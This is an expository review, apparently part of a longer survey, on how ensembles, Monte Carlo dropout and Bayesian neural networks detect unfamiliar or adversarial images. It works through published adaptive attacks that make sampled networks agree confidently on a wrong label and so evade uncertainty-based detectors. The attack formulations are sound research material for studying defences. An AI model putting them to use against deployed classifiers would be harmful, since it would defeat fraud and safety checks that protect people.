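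Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.924. At a true positive rate of 95%, it lowered the false positive rate from 32% to 20%. It also lowered the calibration error on the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images from 0.323 to 0.206.

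Some single networks are better than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a five-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was slightly better at flagging its own errors than a new single-network method, but it scored 84.8 at detecting SVHN, while the single network scored 91.6. In *Perturb and Correct* (2026), an ensemble made by perturbing one trained network had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.879, while a score that measures the distance between an image's features and those of each training class reached 0.926.

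The result was the opposite on hospital records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether an ensemble trained on intensive-care patients could detect newborns as unfamiliar. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for a score that uses only the largest predicted probability. Scores added to an already trained model can also fail altogether. Across 264 tests on predicting material properties, *MOOD* (2026) reports a median AUROC within 0.01 of guessing for every unsupervised detector.

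Two more benchmarks show the limits of deep ensembles. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) finds that, with a memory budget of three sets of network weights, deep ensembles detect unfamiliar images very well when the networks are small but get progressively worse as the networks grow. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tests how often prediction intervals contain the true value of a measured quantity. A deep ensemble's intervals did so 96% of the time on data like the training data, but under the hardest shift, no method that answered every query kept its intended coverage.

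### How much of the gain comes from disagreement

In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble members disagreed on average about seven times as much on house numbers as on CIFAR-10 images (0.277 against 0.037). But the entropy of a single network also rose about sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.48. The members' disagreement may therefore add little information beyond one network's own uncertainty.

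Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the variance between members was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty per member, the variance was nearly the same, and the remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Their shifted images show the same classes as the training data, so the result may not hold for new kinds of object.

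They also find that a larger single network matches an ensemble's accuracy and calibration on shifted data if the two are equally accurate on ordinary data. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their networks and seen no improvement under medium or strong distortion. Both findings can be true if the wider networks never matched the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary data.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, tested a five-member ensemble on new kinds of object by mixing CIFAR-10 images with house numbers. The house numbers had higher total entropy on average, but many CIFAR-10 images had equally high entropy, and disagreement did not separate the two groups. A threshold that rejects the house numbers therefore also rejects many valid images. Aldomà and colleagues also point out that disagreement, measured by mutual information, cannot exceed $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats for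 five members, a limit reached when each member is certain of a different class.

The more dangerous case is a low score on a strange input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals. The classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits best, and its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from both animals. The same is true of four more classifiers trained on the same cats and dogs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that measuring disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs. Engineers have to test whether ensemble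 members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### At most one false alarm in a hundred

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1%, because users come to ignore a system that raises more false alarms. Its score is the area under this part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives roughly the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches, averaged over these thresholds.

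The main detector runs each of five networks ten times with dropout left on, then computes mutual information from the fifty predictions. One test uses images of pure Gaussian noise, which no person would mistake for a digit or a photograph.

| Training data | Disagreement score on noise | Share of noise images caught | Score using the largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 6% | 0.50 |
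| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.99 | 98% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.70 |
| SVHN | 0.89 | 78% | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.67 | 34% | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, even Gaussian noise fails to trigger popular detectors. This is true of the MNIST ensemble, but the CIFAR-10 ensemble caught essentially all of the noise. The MNIST result is still striking because the same ensemble detects noise well at false positive rates above about 1%, which almost entirely determine the ordinary AUROC.

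Everett and colleagues report even lower scores for a "deep ensemble", including 0.50 on noise after training on MNIST. But its members had trained partly on adversarial images, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary deep ensembles. All the networks also trained for only ten passes through the data.

To fix this, the researchers trained the members together to disagree more as an image moves further from the training data. This raised the noise score to 1.00 on four of the datasets and to 0.91 on ImageNet. The training also lowered classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 ensemble's score for detecting house numbers fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

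### When disagreement helps to find errors

A bank may care less about whether a scan is unusual than about whether its label is wrong. If the clerk can check only one cheque in ten, the bank needs a score that puts the errors first. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, ask whether disagreement improves this ranking when the ensemble's average confidence is already known. In their model the true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and member $m$ returns the logit

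$$a_m=y\mu+u+\varepsilon_m.$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the correct signal, and $u$ is an error that all members share, with standard deviation $s$. Member $m$'s own error is $\varepsilon_m$, with standard deviation $\tau_0$ on ordinary inputs and a larger $\tau_1$ on shifted ones. All the errors are Gaussian, and the ensemble predicts the sign of the average logit.

The shared error shifts every member's logit by the same amount, so the spread of the logits reflects only the members' own errors. Averaging over $M$ members divides the variance of those errors by $M$ but leaves the shared error unchanged. In a large ensemble, most wrong answers therefore come from the shared error, which does not affect the spread.

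The paper's central proposition makes this exact. Take two inputs whose average logits are equally far from zero, one ordinary and one shifted, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities that the ensemble is wrong about each. Then

$$0\le q_1-q_0\le\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}.$$

Suppose $\mu=1$, $s=0.5$, $\tau_0=0.3$ and $\tau_1=0.9$, and consider inputs whose average logit is 0.3 from zero. An ensemble with five members is wrong on 10% of these inputs if they are ordinary and 19% if they are shifted, so it helps to know which kind an input is. With fifty members, the error rates are 8.5% and 9.5%. The spread of fifty logits identifies shifted inputs much more reliably than the spread of five, but the error rates are then so close that identifying shifted inputs hardly helps to find errors.

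Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members in 40 settings, with a reviewer who checks 10% of the cases. Ranking cases by disagreement alone caught between 13 and 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. Disagreement can be high when the average is well on the correct side of the decision boundary, and low when every member is close to the boundary. A score that combined the average logit with the spread according to the model gained at most 3.7 points over entropy.

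These results have limits, most of which the paper states. The proposition concerns the sign of the average logit, but the simulations average probabilities, which can give a different label. For logits of 3, 3 and −7, the average logit is negative but the average probability is 0.64. The bound holds separately for each distance from zero and does not limit how many errors a ranking can detect. Bernardino and Aparicio did not test any trained networks, and real members may share systematic errors that a Gaussian term describes badly. The model also draws the shared error at random, whereas an attacker would try to make it large.

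### AUROC and the worst input

The AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, so one of $m$ unfamiliar test inputs can change it by at most $1/m$. If one of 10,000 unfamiliar images gets the lowest score of all, the AUROC falls by at most 0.0001, which usually disappears when researchers round to three decimals.

AUROC and calibration error depend only on the inputs in the test set. If every ensemble member shared the deceptive model's error on images with four faint dots, and no test image had the dots, neither metric would change. An ensemble can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC and still fail completely on an input that an attacker can easily produce.

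The benchmarks support predictions about inputs that arise the same way as the test inputs. The evidence also gives reason to expect an ensemble to do somewhat better than a single member, especially on distorted images. It is much weaker on whether five networks are worth the computation they require, compared with one larger network or a feature-based score.

These predictions can fail even on unaltered images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes tests on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs that its makers selected because a trained network was confident about them. A detection rate measured on a random sample of photographs does not apply to photographs selected this way, and a forger with many genuine scans to choose from can select them in the same way.

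## Dropout and Bayesian neural networks: making sampled networks agree on a wrong answer

If the bank samples new ensemble members for every prediction, a forger who alters a scan must fool networks that haven't been sampled yet. In early 2017 this looked like a serious obstacle. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that networks with dropout left on mislabeled adversarial images but were very uncertain about them. In the same month, researchers at the security company Symantec published a detector based on this effect.

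### The dropout detector

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. For example, almost every setting of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image looks like static, not a digit. A person still reads a 3 as a 3 after it has been altered to make a network classify it as an 8, so Feinman and colleagues inferred that the alteration moves the image off the surface rather than along it towards the real 8s. The training data hardly constrain a network off the surface, so different dropout runs should give different answers.

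Their disagreement score is the variance of the runs' outputs. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$, and there are $L$ runs, the version that Carlini and Wagner tested is

$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2 .$$

The score is zero when all runs return the same probabilities. If every run gives one digit probability 1, but a share $q$ of them return "8" and the rest "3", the score is $2q(1-q)$. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST. If just one such run out of 30 differs from the rest, the score is 0.064, which is high enough for the input to be flagged.

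The detector did well against static attacks. With a false positive rate below 1%, it caught 96% of MNIST images made with FGSM or with JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It caught 75% of the images that Carlini and Wagner made with their stronger attack, and 95% on CIFAR-10.

However, Feinman and colleagues' own results showed that the disagreement score could fail. They tested two versions of iterated FGSM. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised the disagreement score on 83.4% of the images, but the second raised it on only 4.0%. The dropout runs disagree about an image just across the decision boundary, but nearly all of them give the same wrong label to an image far beyond it.

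The full detector still separated the second kind of image from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.954, because it combined disagreement with a measure of how common an image's internal features are. Based on disagreement alone, most of these images would have appeared safer than the originals.

### Why one adaptive attack failed and another worked

Carlini and Wagner first tried an approach that had broken other detectors, which was to treat "adversarial" as an additional class. They gave this class the logit

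$$\big(1+U(x)-\tau\big)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i ,$$

which exceeds the largest ordinary logit exactly when $U(x)>\tau$ (for a positive largest logit). They then searched for images on which the chosen wrong digit had the highest logit of all. The detector still caught 60% of the results.

They traced the failure to $U$ depending on probabilities instead of logits, so no single constant $c$ suits the whole search. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to the logit lead is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.105 when the lead is 2 and 0.000045, about 2,300 times smaller, when it is 10. The pull towards agreement can therefore be strong for one image and negligible for another.

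Their second attack left the detector out of the objective altogether. They drew $K$ dropout masks, each of which fixes the units that are switched off, and kept them for the whole search. This gave them $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$. They then minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

If all $K$ networks return the wrong digit $t$, and $K$ is large enough, a network with a fresh mask will very probably return $t$ too. The variance is then low even though the attacker never computed it. The cut-off at $-\kappa$ also helps, because a network that already returns $t$ with a margin of $\kappa$ contributes no gradient, so the search concentrates on the masks that have not reached that margin.

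This attack succeeded 98% of the time, which requires the networks to agree almost completely. For 30 fresh runs to have a 98% chance of including no confident disagreement, at most about one dropout mask in 1,500 can produce one.

### The cost of agreement

The attack had to change the images more than it did for an undefended network. The average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Whether a person notices the change depends on its size per pixel more than on the relative increase. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 3.68 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 0.13 for each, which a person may notice. A change of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.02 for each, or about five of 255 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner describe the MNIST images as nearing the level of human perceptibility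 and the CIFAR-10 images as entirely imperceptible.

They explain why the attack is harder by comparing dropout with a black-box defence. An attacker who doesn't know the next mask is in much the same position as one who doesn't know the weights. 90% of the MNIST images made this way also fooled a second network trained on different data.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They were judging how much harder dropout made the attacker's task. The detector still fails for a bank whose clerk sees only the flagged cheques, because an imperceptible change succeeds 98% of the time.

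### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal examined the partial exception a year later. They suspected that dropout was at fault because it approximates the Bayesian posterior only crudely, and that uncertainty was still a sound way to detect adversarial images.

To see where dropout fails, they trained a second network to compress MNIST images to two numbers and reconstruct them. Each point on a plane then corresponded to an image, so they could map the mutual information across the plane. Far from the training data they found "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the dropout runs agreed. One such image resembled no digit, yet the network confidently classified it as a 2. They attribute the holes to dropout exploring networks around a single solution, so that the runs share that solution's mistakes. Combining the runs of several separately trained dropout networks into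 one ensemble filled some of the holes, but they left testing this approach against attacks to future work.

They tested a single dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing adversarial images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones, at the smaller of two budgets. The momentum attack is an iterated FGSM whose steps also depend on earlier gradients.

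| Attack | Labels changed | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-type, one step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterated FGSM | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum attack | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that an adversarial image had lower entropy than an ordinary one in 93% of pairs. A detector could therefore reject the most confident predictions, but an attacker who knew about the detector could stop the search earlier. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful, but conceded that dropout alone is not a convincing defence.

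Feng and colleagues later examined Smith and Gal's code and found that even this limited success came from errors. The first was in the use of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the images processed together, but at test time it should use fixed values. The code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, so an image's score could depend on which group it was in.

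The second error affected the noisy images. Their pixel values should have run from about −104 to 131, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the picture and made the images so alike that the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. Because the noisy images counted as ordinary inputs, the adversarial images looked uncertain in comparison.

The third error, the double softmax, weakened the attack itself. A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax again. With two classes, this turns a fully confident prediction of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27. The loss then ranges from 0.31 for a fully confident correct prediction to 1.31 for a fully confident wrong one, instead of from zero to infinity.

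With the errors corrected, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest, whether they measured uncertainty by total entropy or mutual information. A 40-step PGD attack still had shrinking gradients, so they also attacked the network with dropout off, then turned dropout on and lowered the uncertainty from there. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

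### Whether the gradients cancel

If dropout's holes come from a poor approximation, an accurate posterior might not have them. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, went further and argued that a Bayesian network should resist gradient attacks altogether. They assume unlimited training data and a network with unlimited units. Every network in the posterior then fits the data exactly, so the loss is zero on the data manifold and has no slope along it. An attacker can then use only directions that leave the manifold.

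The data do not determine how a network behaves in those directions. For every network that reacts in one way to a step off the surface, another fits the data equally well and reacts in the opposite way. If the prior favours neither, both have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel:

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0 .$$

An attacker who follows the average gradient has no direction to move in, even if each network is easy to fool by itself.

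Every network having an opposite does not quite prove that the average is zero. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves the cancellation for infinitely wide networks when the data manifold is flat. Such a Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose average prediction for an image is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images. For common architectures, these similarities depend on inner products. Moving the image a small step perpendicular to all the training images does not change its inner products with them or, to first order, its length, so the average prediction does not change to first order either.

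MNIST offers an approximate example, since the pixels along the border are zero in nearly every digit. The theorem implies that, to first order, an attacker gains nothing by changing them. But the set of all handwritten 3s and 8s is curved, and Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold only approximately on curved surfaces.

The theorem also does not cover every attack. It concerns the gradient at points on the surface, but PGD often starts from a random point near the image, where nothing ensures that the gradients cancel. Even where the gradient is zero, there may be adversarial inputs nearby. Carbone and colleagues note that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient may still give the attacker a useful direction. They also note that nobody has a rigorous test of how close a real network is to the limit.

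Bortolussi and colleagues add that the cancellation holds only on average, because the gradients of individual networks still vary. This variation could even help a detector that measures disagreement, since a step off the surface that moves half the networks one way and half the other should spread their outputs apart. However, neither paper proves anything about detection, and Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that suitably designed attacks easily fool detectors based on a Bayesian network's uncertainty.

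### How 97% became 2%

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on a network with about 1.8 million weights, which they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They attacked 500 MNIST images with a budget of 0.1, averaging the gradient over 250 posterior samples. The network's accuracy was 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under 15-step PGD, but 85.0% when they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

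They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. It also suggests that the search was not working, because an attacker can always use random changes instead. The worst-case accuracy at this budget was therefore at most 85.0%, whether or not the gradients had vanished.

Feng and colleagues traced the result to the three coding errors listed in the first section. The double softmax reduces a predicted probability of 1 to 0.23 when there are ten digit classes. They fixed the oversized logits by dividing them by 100 during the attack.

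The third error, averaging the members' gradients, amounts to attacking the average loss instead of the loss of the average prediction. To see how this misdirects the search, take two classes and let $p_j$ be the probability that member $j$ gives the true label. Apart from a common factor, the two methods weight the gradient of member $j$'s logit by

$$1-p_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{\bar p}$$

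respectively. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging the gradients gives weights of 0.999, 0.5 and 0.1, so the attack works hardest on the network it has already fooled. The loss of the average gives weights of 0.002, 0.54 and 0.19, so most of the effort goes to the undecided network.

The table compares the published accuracy with the results after the corrections.

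| | FGSM, published | FGSM, corrected | PGD, published | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two PGD columns are not directly comparable. Carbone and colleagues report a budget of 0.1, whereas the appendix on the re-evaluation gives 0.3, and the corrected attack takes 40 steps instead of 15. Some of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% must come from the larger budget. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on networks they had trained with variational inference, and found no marked advantage over ordinary networks. They dispute that the theory explains the experiments, but not that it holds in the infinite limit.

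A third claim of robustness, for a Bayesian network trained with an extra penalty, resulted from a similar error. The evaluation computed the gradient on one randomly drawn network instead of on the average prediction. After Feng and colleagues corrected this and other attack settings, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 fell from 3.64% to 0.04%.

### Lowering accuracy first and uncertainty second

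Changing the label is only half of what a forger needs, because a detector may still flag the image. Feng and colleagues therefore designed PGD+, which has two stages:

1. For 40 steps it raises the loss of the average prediction, using the network's own original answer as the label.
2. From the resulting image it takes another 40 steps that lower the entropy of the average prediction, while staying within the same budget around the original.

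Each step uses ten posterior samples, and the attacker does not need the true labels. The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy from the original image would usually make the network more certain of the right answer, whereas lowering it after the predicted label is wrong tends to make the network more certain of the wrong one. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone, or at a weighted sum of the two goals.

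They measured detection by average selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted images averaged over rejection rates, as in the CIFAR-10 test in the first section. For a network that gets all clean images right and all adversarial ones wrong, they put the best possible result at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%, compared with 50% for random rejection. These limits assume that accuracy changes linearly until the detector has rejected half the images.

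The line is in fact curved, because a perfect detector that has rejected a share $r$ of the images, all adversarial, has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$ on the rest. Averaging this curve gives a best result of about 84.7%. The same calculation for a detector that rejects all the clean images first gives a worst result of about 15.3%.

The table shows results on MNIST for four ways of sampling networks. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight, while function-space variational inference fits a distribution to the network's outputs. In the last two columns, the test set is half digits and half pictures of clothing, and the detector makes an error whenever it accepts a clothing picture. The attacker in these columns alters only the clothing pictures, to make the network more certain about them.

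| | Digits, PGD | Digits, PGD+ | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.16% | 60.16% | 83.92% | 47.16% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.58% | 27.33% | 83.88% | 20.01% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 35.28% | 20.28% | 83.92% | 18.03% |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.79% | 17.52% | 84.10% | 15.45% |

All four methods detected unaltered clothing almost perfectly. After the attack, function-space variational inference had the lowest possible score, rejecting practically every digit before the first piece of clothing. The three methods that need less computation did equally badly on CIFAR-10 when the attacker altered house numbers, scoring between 15.24% and 15.33%.

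The second stage of PGD+ did not always help the attacker. Plain PGD was slightly more effective against dropout on MNIST. An attack that targets only accuracy can make the sampled networks agree confidently on a wrong answer, as the overshooting attack of 2017 did.

### Whether better sampling helps

Under attack, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.16% on MNIST, which is above random rejection and more than twice the score of any of the approximations. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.30%, which is below random, but the approximations scored only 24.17% to 28.89%. Feng and colleagues describe all methods as failing under attack and coming close to the minimum, which is not true of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST. They do note in their discussion that the approximations were less robust than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on these measures.

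The network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has an advantage only in its uncertainty. Under PGD, it classified 0.57% of MNIST images correctly, about the same as the other three, while a single ordinary network classified 1.10% correctly. More accurate sampling did not stop the attacker from changing the label, but it seems to have made it harder to do so while keeping the uncertainty low.

This is encouraging evidence for better sampling, but the network had only 100,000 parameters, and the paper leaves open how larger networks sampled this way would do. To save memory, the researchers trained the network on 10,000 MNIST images. They mention no such limit for the other methods, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference in training data. The network's reported accuracy also differs between the appendix (around 96%) and the main results (99.26%).

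The attack may also have been weaker against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. If its samples vary more, a set of ten represents the posterior less well, and an image that fools one set is less likely to fool another. Feng and colleagues saw no need for larger sets because the attacks already worked, and they did not tune the attacks to bring accuracy to zero. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack left 60% of the images detected until they changed the objective.

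Among the methods that need less computation, there is little sign that a better approximation resists attack better. The paper calls function-space variational inference the state of the art, but it scored lowest of the four methods on MNIST under PGD+. Feng and colleagues suggest that it is more robust than the other two on larger networks. But on CIFAR-10 the three methods scored 20.09%, 19.89% and 19.73% under PGD+, and dropout did best under plain PGD.

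A follow-up from 2025, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, accepts that Bayesian methods do not guarantee resistance and calls PGD+ a heuristic. It replaces the two stages with one objective. The attacker chooses a whole distribution over labels, such as 99% on "8", and searches for the allowed image whose average prediction comes closest to it. For a choice among digits, this amounts to minimising

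$$-\sum_y \pi_A(y)\,\ln \bar p(y\mid x'),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the chosen distribution. Success makes the label wrong and the total entropy low at once, and low entropy leaves little room for mutual information.

The paper also addresses the bias in estimating the loss from only a few sampled networks, which arises because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Suppose half the posterior gives the target label a probability of 0.01 and half gives it 0.99. The true loss is 0.69, but the expected estimate is 2.31 from one sampled network and 0.75 from ten. The method removes this bias from the gradient by combining many small sets of samples with occasional large ones.

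The attack only needs samples from the model, whether from a long simulation or a quick approximation, so a better sampler also helps a white-box attacker. Even an exact sampler would rarely draw a correct model with little posterior weight, as in the example of the four faint dots. A fairer test of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would use the same training images for every method and increase the number of samples per step until the attack stopped improving.

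## Specialist committees and combined detectors: how one attack fools several members

The members in the previous section were all variations on one network. A designer can also make members differ on purpose, hoping that no single image will exploit all their weaknesses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three such systems in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Two had done well against static attacks, and the third combined detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already broken individually.

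### A committee of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné proposed the first system earlier in 2017. Adversarial changes tend to make a network mistake each class for a few particular others, so an altered 3 might often be classified as an 8 or a 5 but hardly ever as a 1. For each class, the designer attacks a network with FGSM and lists the most common wrong classes that together account for 80% of the errors. One specialist network learns only the classes on that list, and another learns only the rest. A single generalist learns all the classes, which makes 21 networks for ten digits.

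The committee accepts a digit with full confidence if the generalist and every specialist that covers the digit predict it. Exactly one specialist in each pair covers any given digit, so eleven networks have to agree. If they don't, the committee takes a majority vote and reports the winning digit's share of the votes as its confidence. The bank can then send low-confidence scans to the clerk.

To pass off a 3 as an 8, a forger has to fool all eleven networks that know the 8. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that each specialist would resist some attacks, so that nobody could fool them all at once. He and colleagues gave each of the eleven its own term in the attack's objective:

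$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j:\,t\in U_j}J\big(F_j(x'),t\big)$$

Here $t$ is the digit the attacker wants, $U_j$ is the set of digits network $j$ covers, $F_j$ gives its logits, and $J$ is the logit penalty from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The sum omits the other ten networks because the unanimity rule does not use their outputs. The objective is the same kind that fooled the dropout detector, with specialists in place of fixed dropout masks.

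He et al. drew 100 MNIST images, kept those that the system classified correctly, and picked a wrong digit for each at random. The attack altered every image so that the members unanimously misclassified it. The average $L_2$ change was 2.50, 81.2% more than was needed to fool a single network. Spread evenly over the image, this is 0.09 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

For 33 of the images, the chosen digit was on the design's list of common confusions. These attacks needed an average change of only 1.86, although they should have been the hardest. Such digits probably look alike, which makes them easier for any system to confuse.

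The figure of 81.2% may overstate what the committee adds. It matches the increase from 1.38 to the committee's 2.50. The same paper gives 1.38 as the average distortion for an undefended network in another experiment, where the attacker seems to have accepted any wrong digit. Forcing a particular wrong digit takes more distortion, even on a single network. Carlini and Wagner needed 2.05 to do this on theirs, and the committee's 2.50 is only 22% higher, although the networks were not the same.

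### Three versions of one image

The second system, feature squeezing, uses only one network to measure disagreement. The network classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. Reducing the colour levels erases small changes to many pixels, while smoothing erases large changes to a few. The score is the largest $L_1$ distance between any two of the network's three lists of class probabilities.

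Rounding colours destroys the gradient, so He and colleagues followed the gradients of the other two versions. At each step they checked whether the image also passed with its colours reduced, and they restarted the attack from many random points. They succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average change was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for an attack on colour reduction alone.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined system took a smaller change than fooling colour reduction alone (0.601 against 0.945). This should hardly be possible, because an image that gets nearly the same wrong output in all three versions will almost always fool the colour-reduced version. The search against colour reduction alone must have missed images with smaller changes. In general, the size of the change an attack finds is only an upper limit on what the best attack would need.

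The altered CIFAR-10 images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the unaltered ones.

### Flag if any detector flags

For the third system, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong's is a network trained to distinguish ordinary images from adversarial ones. Metzen's is similar, but takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as its input. Feinman's is the feature-density part of the detector in the previous section. The system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it.

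Let $D_j(x)$ be the score of detector $j$, with positive values meaning "adversarial". The system flags an image exactly when $D(x)=\max_j D_j(x)$ is positive. The attack treats "adversarial" as an additional class, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout did, and the combined network assigns an image to this class whenever $D(x)$ is positive. An image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class has therefore evaded all three detectors. At each step, the gradient of $D(x)$ is the gradient of the highest-scoring detector alone, so the search lowers that detector's score until another detector scores highest, then lowers that one.

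The average change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 for an unprotected network to 0.18. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, a change of 0.18 is less than one of 255 brightness levels per value. The rule can also increase false alarms. If each of the three detectors wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, together they can flag up to 3%.

To find out why the combination was so weak, He and colleagues attacked each detector alone and tried the resulting images on the other two.

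| Images made on | Fool Gong's | Fool Metzen's | Fool Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Images that evade Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always evade Feinman's too, but the reverse is rare. Transfer therefore doesn't measure how similar two detectors are, since similarity is the same in both directions. Feinman's detector mostly catches images that the others would catch anyway, and it stops only 4% of the images made to evade Gong's.

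The table also implies that an attack on one detector often defeats all three. Of the images made to fool Metzen's detector, 51% also fool Gong's and 92% fool Feinman's, so at least 43% must fool all three. For images made to fool Feinman's, the share is at most 18%. An attacker who can test against only one detector would therefore do better to choose a strong one. Part of this difference may reflect the size of the changes, because a search that stops at the nearest successful image alters the original less when the detector is weak.

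### From four networks to a fifth

All three detectors monitored the same classifier, so the wrong label did not have to transfer between models. To fool a deep ensemble, an attack has to make every member give the same wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied this on five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and chose an unrelated wrong label for each by hand.

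Attacks designed to make one network give any wrong label also fooled another network on 61% to 95% of the photographs. But when an attack aimed for a chosen label, the other network almost never gave that label. The researchers then attacked four networks together by raising the average probability of the chosen label, and tested the images on the fifth. The table shows the share of images that the held-out network assigned the chosen label.

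| Held-out network | Attack on one other network | Attack on all four others |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The attacks on four networks changed the images more, by about 30 brightness levels per colour value instead of 23. The larger changes do not explain the difference, because equally large changes made on one network transferred the label at most 5% of the time. The three ResNets were fooled most often when held out, probably because they have similar designs.

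Even the four attacked networks did not always agree. Each returned the chosen label on between 63% and 99% of the images. An attacker can raise the average probability by making some members very confident and neglecting others. The attack on the specialists instead had a separate term for each network.

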